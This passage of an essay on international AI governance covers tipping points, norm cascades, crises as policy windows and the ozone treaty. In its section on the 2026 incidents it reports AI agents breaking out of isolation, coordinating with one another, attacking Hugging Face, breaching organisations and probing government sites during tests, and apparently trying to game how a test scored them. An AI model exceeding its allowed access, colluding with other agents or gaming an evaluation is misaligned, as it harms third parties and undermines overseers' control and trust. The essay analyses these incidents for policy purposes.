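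In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible and misled each other about the chances of a successful uprising. When about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 and the police did not shoot, others learned that many people shared their views and that protest had become safer. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In an early 1990 survey that Kuran cites, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them, and 5% said they had expected it a year earlier.

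Not everyone accepts that calculations of this kind explain 1989. *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* (Saxonberg, 1999) points out that Czechoslovaks demonstrated after working hours and rarely marched from their workplaces together, so nobody could check who had come or punish those who stayed at home. Saxonberg mainly objects to theories in which groups punish shirkers, but his point also weakens Kuran's theory, because a person gains little reputation by attending unnoticed. In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 citizens of Leipzig. A large share believed that their own actions had been politically influential, whereas Kuran assumes that people disregard such influence. However, the survey took place a year after the protesters had won, when it must have been easy to feel influential.

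A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe private preferences directly, so the theory can explain a quiet country as easily as an uprising. Kuran seems content with this, and titled a later paper *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). His theory is a good reason to distrust apparent stability, but it is little help in predicting when an uprising will happen.

### How large the minority has to be

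Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, set up small artificial societies because nobody can rerun a real revolution with a slightly larger opposition to see what changes. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Players could see only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name.

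The experimenters then introduced confederates who always used the same new name, whatever the others did. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the total and failed to change the convention. By the final round, an average of only 6% of the other players in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other players in each group adopted the new name. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched to the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the tipping point lay between 21% and 25%.

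The model that Centola and colleagues use explains how a quarter of a group can get the other three quarters to adopt a new name. Each player remembers about a dozen past encounters and chooses the name that was more common in them. If 25% of partners use the new name, the chance that a player heard it in at least seven of the last twelve encounters is about 1.4%. At 15%, the chance is about 0.07%, roughly twenty times smaller. Players who have such a run of encounters switch, which makes the next player a little more likely to switch. If the minority is too small, converts are so rare that each one keeps meeting users of the old name and changes back, as the converts in the five failed groups did.

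Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal figure. In their model, people with longer memories are harder to convert, although the minority needed is still well below half. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical models that put the tipping point at 10% to 40%, accounts of women in leadership positions that put it at 30% to 40%, and cases of linguistic, political and social change in which 0.3% was enough. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so a campaigner cannot know how many allies to look for.

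The experiment also made the newcomers' task easier because neither name was better than the other, so players only had to match their partners. Restraint on AI has drawbacks even when others join in, which is why the ten-actor example had no tipping point without penalties. The 25% figure is therefore most relevant to choices that resemble conventions, such as which safety test to use or how to report an incident, where developers and governments benefit mainly from doing the same thing as each other.

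### Cascades among states

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe a similar process among states. At first, committed people and organisations persuade one government after another to adopt a new norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour. Once enough governments have adopted it, others follow largely because of their example. They want to appear legitimate abroad and to their own citizens, and their leaders want other leaders to think well of them. Eventually the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone discusses it.

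Women's suffrage is one example. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, a rate of roughly one every four years. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, or more than two a year. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries adopted it even where there was no domestic pressure.

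The twenty states that had given women the vote by 1930 were about a third of the total. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before a third of states have adopted it, and the campaign against landmines, which had the support of about 60 governments shortly before its treaty, fits the pattern. They call the idea tentative and concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. Both campaigns succeeded, so they cannot show how often a norm reaches a third of states and then stalls. Imitation was probably not the only reason women's suffrage spread faster after 1930, since France, Italy and Japan all adopted it during the final phase of the Second World War or just after it.

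A third of today's 193 UN members would be about 64 states. Whether AI has passed that point depends on which level of commitment is counted. All UN members supported the General Assembly's first major resolution on AI, but far fewer than 64 states have signed the Council of Europe's convention. A government can endorse a norm without expecting to change anything, so a count of supporters means little unless support requires governments to give something up.

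### What people think about restraining AI

People in a democracy can safely tell a pollster that they want AI regulation, so their views are easier to learn than those of East Germans were in 1988. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reports that 58% of American adults worried more that their government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 56% of AI experts. The two groups agreed on this even though 51% of the public was more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with 15% of the experts.

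Opinions about slowing down are less uniform. In a 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute is not neutral, and the word "superhuman" probably encourages caution. AI researchers were more divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, found disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, although most wanted research on reducing the risks to have higher priority.

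Legislators' votes provide some evidence of their views. The European Parliament's vote for an AI treaty suggests broad support for restraint, but the members knew the resolution would not bind anyone. They also voted as party members, with colleagues and voters watching, so the result is a poor guide to what they think in private.

If people underestimate how many others agree with them, they may hold back even though their thresholds have already been met. The best evidence of this error comes from climate policy. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but that people estimated the figure in their country at only 43% on average. Someone who would contribute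 if half of the others did would therefore stay out by mistake. Politicians' offices can make similar errors. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff often misjudged what their constituents wanted.

Climate change has been a political issue for much longer than AI, so the gap may be a different size for AI. If there is a similar gap, publishing the true figures could bring some people and politicians closer to acting. However, agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and a voter can support regulation without ever choosing a candidate because of it. Kuran's preference falsification seems more likely inside AI companies and government ministries, where speaking up can damage a career. Open letters and staff petitions matter partly because they show employees how many colleagues agree with them.

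Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that attitudes to AI could shift abruptly before the most advanced systems exist, because people respond to what they expect AI to do. He compares this to a bank run. The argument is theoretical. He also expects mobilisation to provoke counter-mobilisation. A sudden change in opinion could therefore produce two large, hostile camps, which would make agreement harder.

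### When the holdouts are the most powerful states

Even a cascade through most of the world's governments might achieve little if the leading AI powers stayed out. Counting states equally hides this problem. Kuran's model weights people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A similar model could weight states by their share of the world's advanced computing power.

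Suppose two states each hold 40% of that computing power, and each would restrain itself only once a coalition holding at least half of the total had done so. If every other state joined, the coalition would have about 190 members but only 20% of the computing power, and the cascade would stop there. If one of the two then joined for its own reasons, the coalition would hold 60%, and the other would follow. In this example, one large state's decision matters more than those of all the small states combined, although the coalition still needs their 20% to reach half.

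Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines. But Finnemore and Sikkink do not think every critical state has to agree. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty, and the norm spread anyway. Powerful states do not have to go first either. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led the way on women's suffrage, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

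This reply works less well for frontier AI. A country that gives women the vote improves its own citizens' lives whatever other countries do, so even a partial cascade is worth having. But if the main danger comes from the single most advanced AI system, a coalition without the country building it may not reduce the risk much. The United States and China are therefore critical states by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, and the landmine case gives little reason to expect success without them.

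Some smaller states could still have more influence than their size suggests. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. If such governments restricted sales to countries that refused restraint, they would make racing less attractive, as the penalties did in the ten-actor example. But they would lose a lot of revenue and risk retaliation, so they would probably not do this unless a large coalition supported them.

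Finnemore and Sikkink think a state's moral standing can also make it critical, as South Africa's did for the landmine ban under Nelson Mandela, especially with other African governments. But they expect states that feel insecure about their international status to adopt new norms most eagerly, and that does not describe the United States well. Early movers may help more by working out a rule in practice. If 60 governments had already tested one, the United States and China would have fewer details to negotiate, but each would still need to believe that the other would hold back too.

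## What crises and warning incidents do to the chances of agreement

Rival governments' expectations of each other tend to change slowly through diplomacy, but a disaster can change them within a week. Many people who work on AI governance therefore put their hopes in a warning shot, an event that makes an extreme future risk credible to the public and to governments but is not itself a global catastrophe. Past disasters only partly support this hope. One nuclear accident led to two treaties within five months, while another with the same official severity rating led to a voluntary plan.

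### How a shock opens a window, and why it closes

Governments often ignore a problem for decades and then act on it within months. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this in the 1980s with three "streams" that usually run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they should fix. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals, the best of which are detailed and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. When a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, they create a policy window, which is usually short. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) traces Kingdon's idea of separate streams to an earlier account of organisations as "garbage cans", in which problems and solutions exist independently and combine unpredictably.

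Disasters act mainly on the problem stream. Researchers use the term focusing event for a sudden, rare and harmful event that pushes an issue up the agenda. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They also set off disputes over what had happened, as some groups tried to widen the issue and others to contain it. An AI accident would probably lead safety campaigners to warn of something worse to come and the company responsible to describe it as a configuration error.

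According to Signé's summary of the research, whether a focusing event opens a policy window depends largely on whether the public already cared about the issue, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Someone also has to connect the event to a proposal. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they can be prominent lobbyists or little-known analysts.

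Later researchers divided the policy window into an agenda window and a decision window. The agenda window opens when a problem gets attention, and it may produce only a commitment to do something. The decision window opens when politicians could adopt a measure. The work then is bargaining and building coalitions, and it is often done by different people than in the agenda window. The distinction is useful for international agreements because a shock can produce a declaration within weeks but leave the hard bargaining until after the public has lost interest.

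Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) that crises shorten decision times and weaken the people who can normally block a decision. These effects last only until attention moves on, officials return to their usual roles, the affected interests regroup, or another crisis begins. A treaty has to survive these changes because national ratification comes last.

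A shock can also make rivals less willing to cooperate, as the model by Roussel and colleagues helps to show. In it, two evenly matched states will each agree to pause if the other does, but only if C, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of winning safely, is above about 1.6. Suppose a government puts C at 2, and then an AI system breaks into a foreign army's network. The government doubles its estimate of the harm AI could do. But it also sees how useful such a system would be to its own spies, so it triples its estimate of the benefit. C falls to about 1.3, and the government now prefers to race whatever its rival does. It might still prefer a joint pause if the incident also convinced it that a catastrophe was more likely than the model assumes.

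Nuclear accidents are simpler in this respect, because no government envies the owner of a melted reactor.

### Three nuclear accidents and two treaties

On 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction and operator errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. A presidential commission's report led to reforms of operator training and emergency planning, and the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance.

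Other governments tried to learn from the accident. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and foreign safety authorities revised their training and emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both Cold War blocs belonged, reviewed its safety standards and in 1982 began inspecting plants at their governments' request. All of this was voluntary. The accident had done almost no harm abroad, and the failures were in American regulation, which the United States could correct alone.

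The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across Europe as far as Scandinavia and Germany. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. It did not disclose the full extent of the damage until 25 August. The delay showed that international law did not oblige a state to warn its neighbours about a release of radiation. Within five months of the explosion, states agreed two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on early notification of accidents and the other on assistance.

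The IAEA made much of this speed possible. It already employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The Soviet government might well have refused to attend a conference that Western governments had called to discuss its own disaster. Negotiations that start without such a body usually take longer. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a far more complicated text, took nine years to negotiate, and even the landmine treaty took 14 months, though its negotiators deliberately moved fast.

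The two conventions also required relatively little of governments. A duty to report accidents requires almost nothing of a government until it has one, and neither convention set rules for how governments build or run their reactors. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a crisis can produce binding law quickly, but weaker evidence that it can produce binding limits on an activity governments value.

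Plant operators also responded to Chernobyl by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They modelled its peer inspections on those of the American institute that the industry had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The earlier accident therefore did influence international practice, but only after a much worse one spread the idea.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but it produced only a non-binding action plan. This is evidence against theories that explain agreement mainly by institutions, because the IAEA still existed and nobody disputed where the radiation came from. One reason may be that Japan suffered most of the harm. The 1986 conventions had also already supplied the most obviously missing rules, and the remaining questions, about how each state regulates its own plants,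 were harder. If that is right, a crisis may produce the most law when it is the first to expose a missing rule. States have agreed to hardly any binding rules on AI, so the first serious cross-border accident could have a larger effect than later ones.

### Crises in finance, computing and health

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit every major economy at about the same time. Banks failed, credit markets froze and more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic coordination, and governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an older, weaker body to oversee the financial system. Regulators also agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most major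 financial jurisdictions, including the United States and China, follow it.

Basel III may be the most encouraging precedent for AI, because two rival powers accepted the same demanding rules and applied them to powerful companies. They did it without a treaty, since each jurisdiction writes the standards into its own rules. But governments had a strong domestic reason to act, because a bank failure hurts the country where it happens. A government therefore gains from making its own banks safer even if other countries are slow to follow. In the ten-actor example, by contrast, each actor bore the full burden of its restraint and received only a tenth of the benefit.

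Speed also made the new rules less fair. Rich economies dominated the institutions that wrote them, and poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that after an AI crisis, too, governments that have prepared will shape the rules and the others will have to accept them. They also warn that rules made without preparation may be badly designed and prone to failure. Because an emergency weakens the people who usually block decisions, it can also make bad decisions easier to pass.

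The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what can happen when no institution is responsible. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It affected more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, forcing them to cancel appointments. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and about $8 billion worldwide. An independent researcher had stopped the spread by the first evening by registering an internet domain name.

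After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any body with the authority or a prepared mechanism to act. The attack may also have been too easy to fix, since Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier and hospitals could install it without a treaty. They credit WannaCry with helping to clarify that states should not attack critical infrastructure such as hospitals. However, the UN norms against such attacks date from as early as 2015, so WannaCry may have reinforced them but did not create them.

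COVID-19 was the largest of the three shocks but did not produce the strongest agreement, so the size of a shock does not decide the response. Official figures put the death toll at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, but it could not enforce anything, and governments set their own policies. China tried to eliminate the virus through strict controls, while Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures. Rich countries bought up the early vaccines.

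During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists cooperated much better than governments did. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome in early January 2020, which helped others develop vaccines quickly. But whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory became a political dispute, and the United States and China blamed each other. After Chernobyl, by contrast, nobody could seriously deny which reactor had exploded. An AI disaster could easily be more like COVID-19, since investigators might be unable to tell whether a model malfunctioned, a customer misused it or a foreign government directed it.

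The pandemic may also have worn people out. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes COVID-19 as a massive focusing event accompanied by a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation. The word "numbing" in the title suggests that a larger shock does not always have a larger effect. A disaster that lasts for years, and that people keep arguing about, can become part of ordinary life before governments agree on a response.

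### A pandemic treaty that nobody can ratify yet

COVID-19 eventually led to a treaty. In December 2021, nearly two years after the emergency began, WHO member states agreed to negotiate one, and they took more than three years to finish the main text. They adopted it at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the treaty as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*, states cannot begin to consider ratification until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them.

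KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that countries secured the votes for the main text only by postponing these details. The dispute is about who has to act first. Wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have immediate access to data on a new pathogen. Lower-income countries, which remember waiting for vaccines during COVID-19, want guarantees that they will receive the products developed from any samples they hand over. Some want the data kept in a closed database, open only to users who sign a contract with WHO. Wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines produced in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they object to requiring contracts for data access because this would slow research when speed matters most.

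James Love, who runs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed a compromise. Researchers would use the data freely, and a company would have to accept conditions only when it wanted to sell a resulting product in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another non-profit, replies that by then the countries that supplied the data would have lost their leverage, and a company could refuse the conditions. Lower-income countries would again have to go first, giving up the data at once and receiving only a promise in return.

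WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that its members needed more time. An eighth round of talks in September achieved little, and that month one of the accord's original architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). A ninth round ended on 13 November without a finished annex, although the Brazilian co-chair said delegates had made significant progress (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*). Three more sessions will follow between January and March 2027. The target is the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the emergency began.

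The United States has left WHO and no longer takes part in the negotiations. It is instead signing its own deals with individual countries, some of which provide health aid in return for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, told KBIA that these deals were like "termites in the wood" of the house the negotiators were trying to build. A country that gets something it wants from a separate deal has less reason to hold out for the common system or make concessions to it.

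An earlier deadline might not have helped the negotiators much with the annex. In 2021, when public attention was at its height, rich countries were competing for vaccines and had the strongest reason to refuse to share them. The pandemic made a treaty seem necessary, but it also gave lower-income countries good reason to distrust rich countries' promises.

### Two lists of conditions

These histories and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 suggest that a warning shot is most likely to lead to an international agreement when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives align, and a solution is ready. Wilkinson and colleagues draw on a partly different set of cases and identify four factors: the framing of an incident as a shared crisis, legitimate authority, institutional pathways for turning decisions into action, and aligned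 incentives.

| Condition suggested by the cases | Closest factor in Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Existing institution | Institutional pathways and legitimate authority |
| Clear attribution | Framing |
| Harm across borders | None of the four |
| Political alignment | Aligned incentives |
| Available solution | Institutional pathways, in part |

The two lists overlap most on institutions. Both imply that governments in a crisis use the bodies they already have and rarely build new ones in time. The lists differ on how much the facts of a disaster matter. Attribution is about whether investigators can establish the cause, while framing is about how people interpret it. An incident with a clear cause can still be treated as a minor technical fault. This difference matters for AI because the developer usually holds most of the evidence and is often the first to explain what happened.

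The four factors do not include cross-border harm, but Wilkinson and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the ideal crisis as one that hurts all major powers equally. Chernobyl fits this description poorly because the Soviet Union and its neighbours suffered far more than the United States. Harm that crosses some borders may be enough for a modest treaty, but equal harm seems more important for limits on frontier AI, since a government that escaped the damage might see a chance to overtake a rival that did not.

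According to the paper's practical advice, comprehensive governance is also most likely after an economic or infrastructure crisis that hits all the major powers, but narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on quickly. Both could be true if the first kind supports ambitious rules and the second modest ones, which is roughly what the financial crisis and Chernobyl produced.

The table below applies the five conditions to the six cases. The entries are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

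| Event | Institution | Attribution | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Solution ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Clear | No | Weak | Mostly domestic | Voluntary reviews |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Clear | Yes | Strong | Yes | Two binding conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Clear | Limited | Weak | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| Financial crisis | Yes | Clear | Yes | Strong | Partly | Common standards, no treaty |
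| WannaCry | No | Came later | Yes | Weak | Yes, a patch | Very little |
| COVID-19 | Yes, but weak | Disputed | Yes | Weak | Partly | Treaty adopted, not in force |

COVID-19 fits the conditions badly but still produced a treaty text, which the financial crisis did not. However, the pandemic treaty does not yet bind any state, while the banking standards that followed the financial crisis have changed what banks do. If the aim is to change behaviour, ranking the two crises by whether they produced a treaty would put them in the wrong order.

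Political alignment is also hard to judge independently of the result. An analyst who calls politics favourable in 1986 because states signed two conventions, and unfavourable in 2011 because they did not, cannot use alignment to predict agreement. Using it for AI would require saying beforehand what counts as alignment, such as public statements from both Washington and Beijing that they would accept a particular rule.

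Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, which could occur in 32 combinations even if each were simply present or absent. The cases are also famous, and researchers who choose events that people still discuss tend to miss near-disasters that governments noticed briefly and forgot. Shocks therefore probably lead to agreements less often than the table suggests.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

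Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was running the agents to test their hacking abilities. On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

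Other incidents came to light in the following weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

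The Hugging Face attack met the condition of attribution better than it met the others. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The Soviet Union took far longer to give a full account of Chernobyl. But the quick attribution depended on OpenAI's willingness to look for the cause and publish what it found. A company or government with more to hide could have stayed silent, and there is no equivalent of the Forsmark radiation detectors to reveal such an incident.

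The cause of the agents' behaviour leaves more room for argument. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the test scored them more than to steal the answers. The incident could accurately be described as a badly contained exam or as hundreds of AI systems organising an attack that nobody had asked for, and these descriptions support very different policies. A third framing, focused on the economy, may be more effective in American politics. A 2024 study that Signé cites found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics.

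The attack was a weaker case of cross-border harm, and in this respect it looks more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. One American company's agents had broken into another American company, and nobody is known to have died. Foreign developers had some reason to worry because they rely on Hugging Face, but the obvious remedy was for American authorities to supervise American laboratories.

No institution could have filled the role the IAEA did in 1986 either. The international network of AI institutes has technical expertise, but in March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues were still recommending that governments give the institutes formal roles in a crisis. The only binding treaty on AI was not yet in force. A rule that developers must report serious incidents to other governments would be the natural counterpart of the first Chernobyl convention, and it would impose a small burden compared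 with other AI agreements. But governments would have had to decide who should receive the reports before negotiating the rest.

Political incentives were mixed. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Several companies also paused some of their own work. A shock can produce communication channels and voluntary commitments like these without creating an opportunity for a binding agreement.

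It is difficult to tell how much of this the attack caused. It clearly led to the US Senate inquiry, which concerned the breach itself. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. More capable models were also appearing during the same months, and these would have worried governments even without the attack.

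The lack of a treaty by early October 2026 is not strong evidence that the attack failed as a warning. Less than three months had passed since the attack, and the Chernobyl conventions took five months even with the IAEA to draft them. But as similar incidents recur without killing anyone, governments and the public may come to see them as a normal part of testing AI. These incidents could also help, as Three Mile Island did, if companies and regulators respond by developing inspection methods that other countries can copy after a worse one.

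## What has to be ready beforehand: drafts, institutions, substitutes and treaty rules

The Chernobyl conventions came quickly because the IAEA was already in place. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Chemists had published the warning about them in 1974, and diplomats had been preparing for almost a decade when formal talks opened in December 1986. Governments signed the protocol nine months later.

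### Thirteen years from warning to signature

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace more hazardous refrigerants, and manufacturers later used these gases in air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a reaction that leaves the chlorine free to destroy more.

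The United States made and used about a third of the world's CFCs, and its chemical industry resisted controls. DuPont, the largest producer, later explained that it had thought there was time to wait, because the theory predicted only gradual damage and research seemed likely to settle the matter fairly soon. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so a late cut cannot quickly undo the damage. Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, claims that the company suspended its research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan took office, because it no longer expected political pressure.

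Diplomats began work while the science was still in dispute. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes how the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened a meeting in 1977 that agreed on a plan of action. In 1980, Norway hosted like-minded governments that decided to push for a treaty, and a working group started drafting in January 1982. The working group could not agree on any limits, so it proposed a framework convention, which sets up cooperation and leaves the obligations to later protocols.

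Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It did not require any country to cut its use of CFCs, but officials from six countries, known as the Toronto Group, had proposed an accompanying resolution calling for talks on a protocol with real obligations. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. When the public became alarmed, governments already had a forum and a mandate to negotiate, and the delegates knew one another.

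UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, then set a deadline by announcing that governments would sign in the autumn of 1987. He negotiated behind closed doors and put forward his own proposals, based on what difficult delegates had told him in confidence. Industry representatives took part in informal workshops before the talks. On 16 September 1987, 24 nations and the European Community signed a treaty that would freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level and halve it by mid-1999.

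Admirers call the ozone negotiations a triumph of foresight, but *Global environmental politics* offers another reading, in which the negotiations worked but governments started them too late. By the early 1990s, ozone losses seemed to be accelerating and spreading into the summer months. Preparation sped up the last stage, but the process as a whole was still slow.

### What DuPont had ready, and when

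Before the treaty was signed, Montague reported in *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* that the company, which made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs, supported worldwide production limits. In 1987, however, DuPont still told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". These dates do not quite fit the popular account that DuPont supported the treaty because it had already developed profitable substitutes.

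These two positions are consistent. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and environmental groups were suing for further restrictions. DuPont would have lost customers to foreign competitors under a purely American limit, whereas a worldwide limit would bind those competitors too. A treaty could therefore solve DuPont's own collective action problem.

DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until after the treaty was signed. According to Greenpeace, DuPont's chairman was still writing to senators on 4 March 1988 as part of a campaign against effective controls. Later that month, DuPont called for a total phase-out and said new findings had convinced it that the treaty's 50% cut was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, describes nearly two decades of wavering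 before the announcement.

Even then, substitutes for key uses such as refrigeration were at least five years away, according to company officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. According to a technical paper on refrigeration that UNEP hosts, nobody was testing a substitute for low-temperature equipment when the paper was written.

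DuPont did have a lead in research, although competitors in Japan and elsewhere were working on the same problem. The market was worth $2.7 billion a year. Substitutes that cost more than CFCs would not sell while CFCs were available, so the research would pay off only if governments removed CFCs from the market. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a company representative urges all nations to ratify faster, which makes commercial sense for a firm that has promised to leave a market and wants its competitors to leave too. The treaty could therefore proceed before substitutes were finished, but it needed a major producer that expected to do well under the new rules and a deadline that others believed in.

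### Rules that made joining pay

UNEP's *Article 16* set the Montreal Protocol's entry into force for 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven parties had ratified it and that together they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. Both conditions were met on time. The consumption threshold meant that eleven small states could not have brought the treaty into force, and that the United States, with about a third of world consumption, could almost have blocked it alone.

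The same rule would be awkward for AI. According to a 2025 count cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States hosts most AI supercomputers. The American government could therefore block any treaty that needed members with two-thirds of the world's advanced computing power to take effect. With a threshold below half, the treaty could take effect without the United States, whose participation matters most.

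The protocol also restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and some products containing them. Only about 15 manufacturers made the chemicals when the ozone hole first caused alarm, so once the producing countries had joined, an outsider would have struggled to buy CFCs. Trade limits of this kind cost members only a few export customers but are expensive for outsiders, which is unusual for a penalty.

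Poorer countries objected for a different reason, because they had done little to cause the problem and could not easily afford the replacements. The original protocol gave them ten extra years, but in March 1989 they opposed a faster timetable because of the costs and the scientific uncertainty, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The following year, governments meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed incremental costs, or the difference between what a country spends on complying and what it would have spent anyway.

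India had worried about depending on foreign technology, and the fund helped to persuade China to join. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and a decision needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can dominate it. By November 2023, contributions had reached $5 billion, a modest sum for changing refrigeration worldwide. A comparable fund for AI would have to compensate countries for forgoing much larger gains, if they believe forecasts of what advanced AI will do for their economies.

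### A weak treaty that could get stronger

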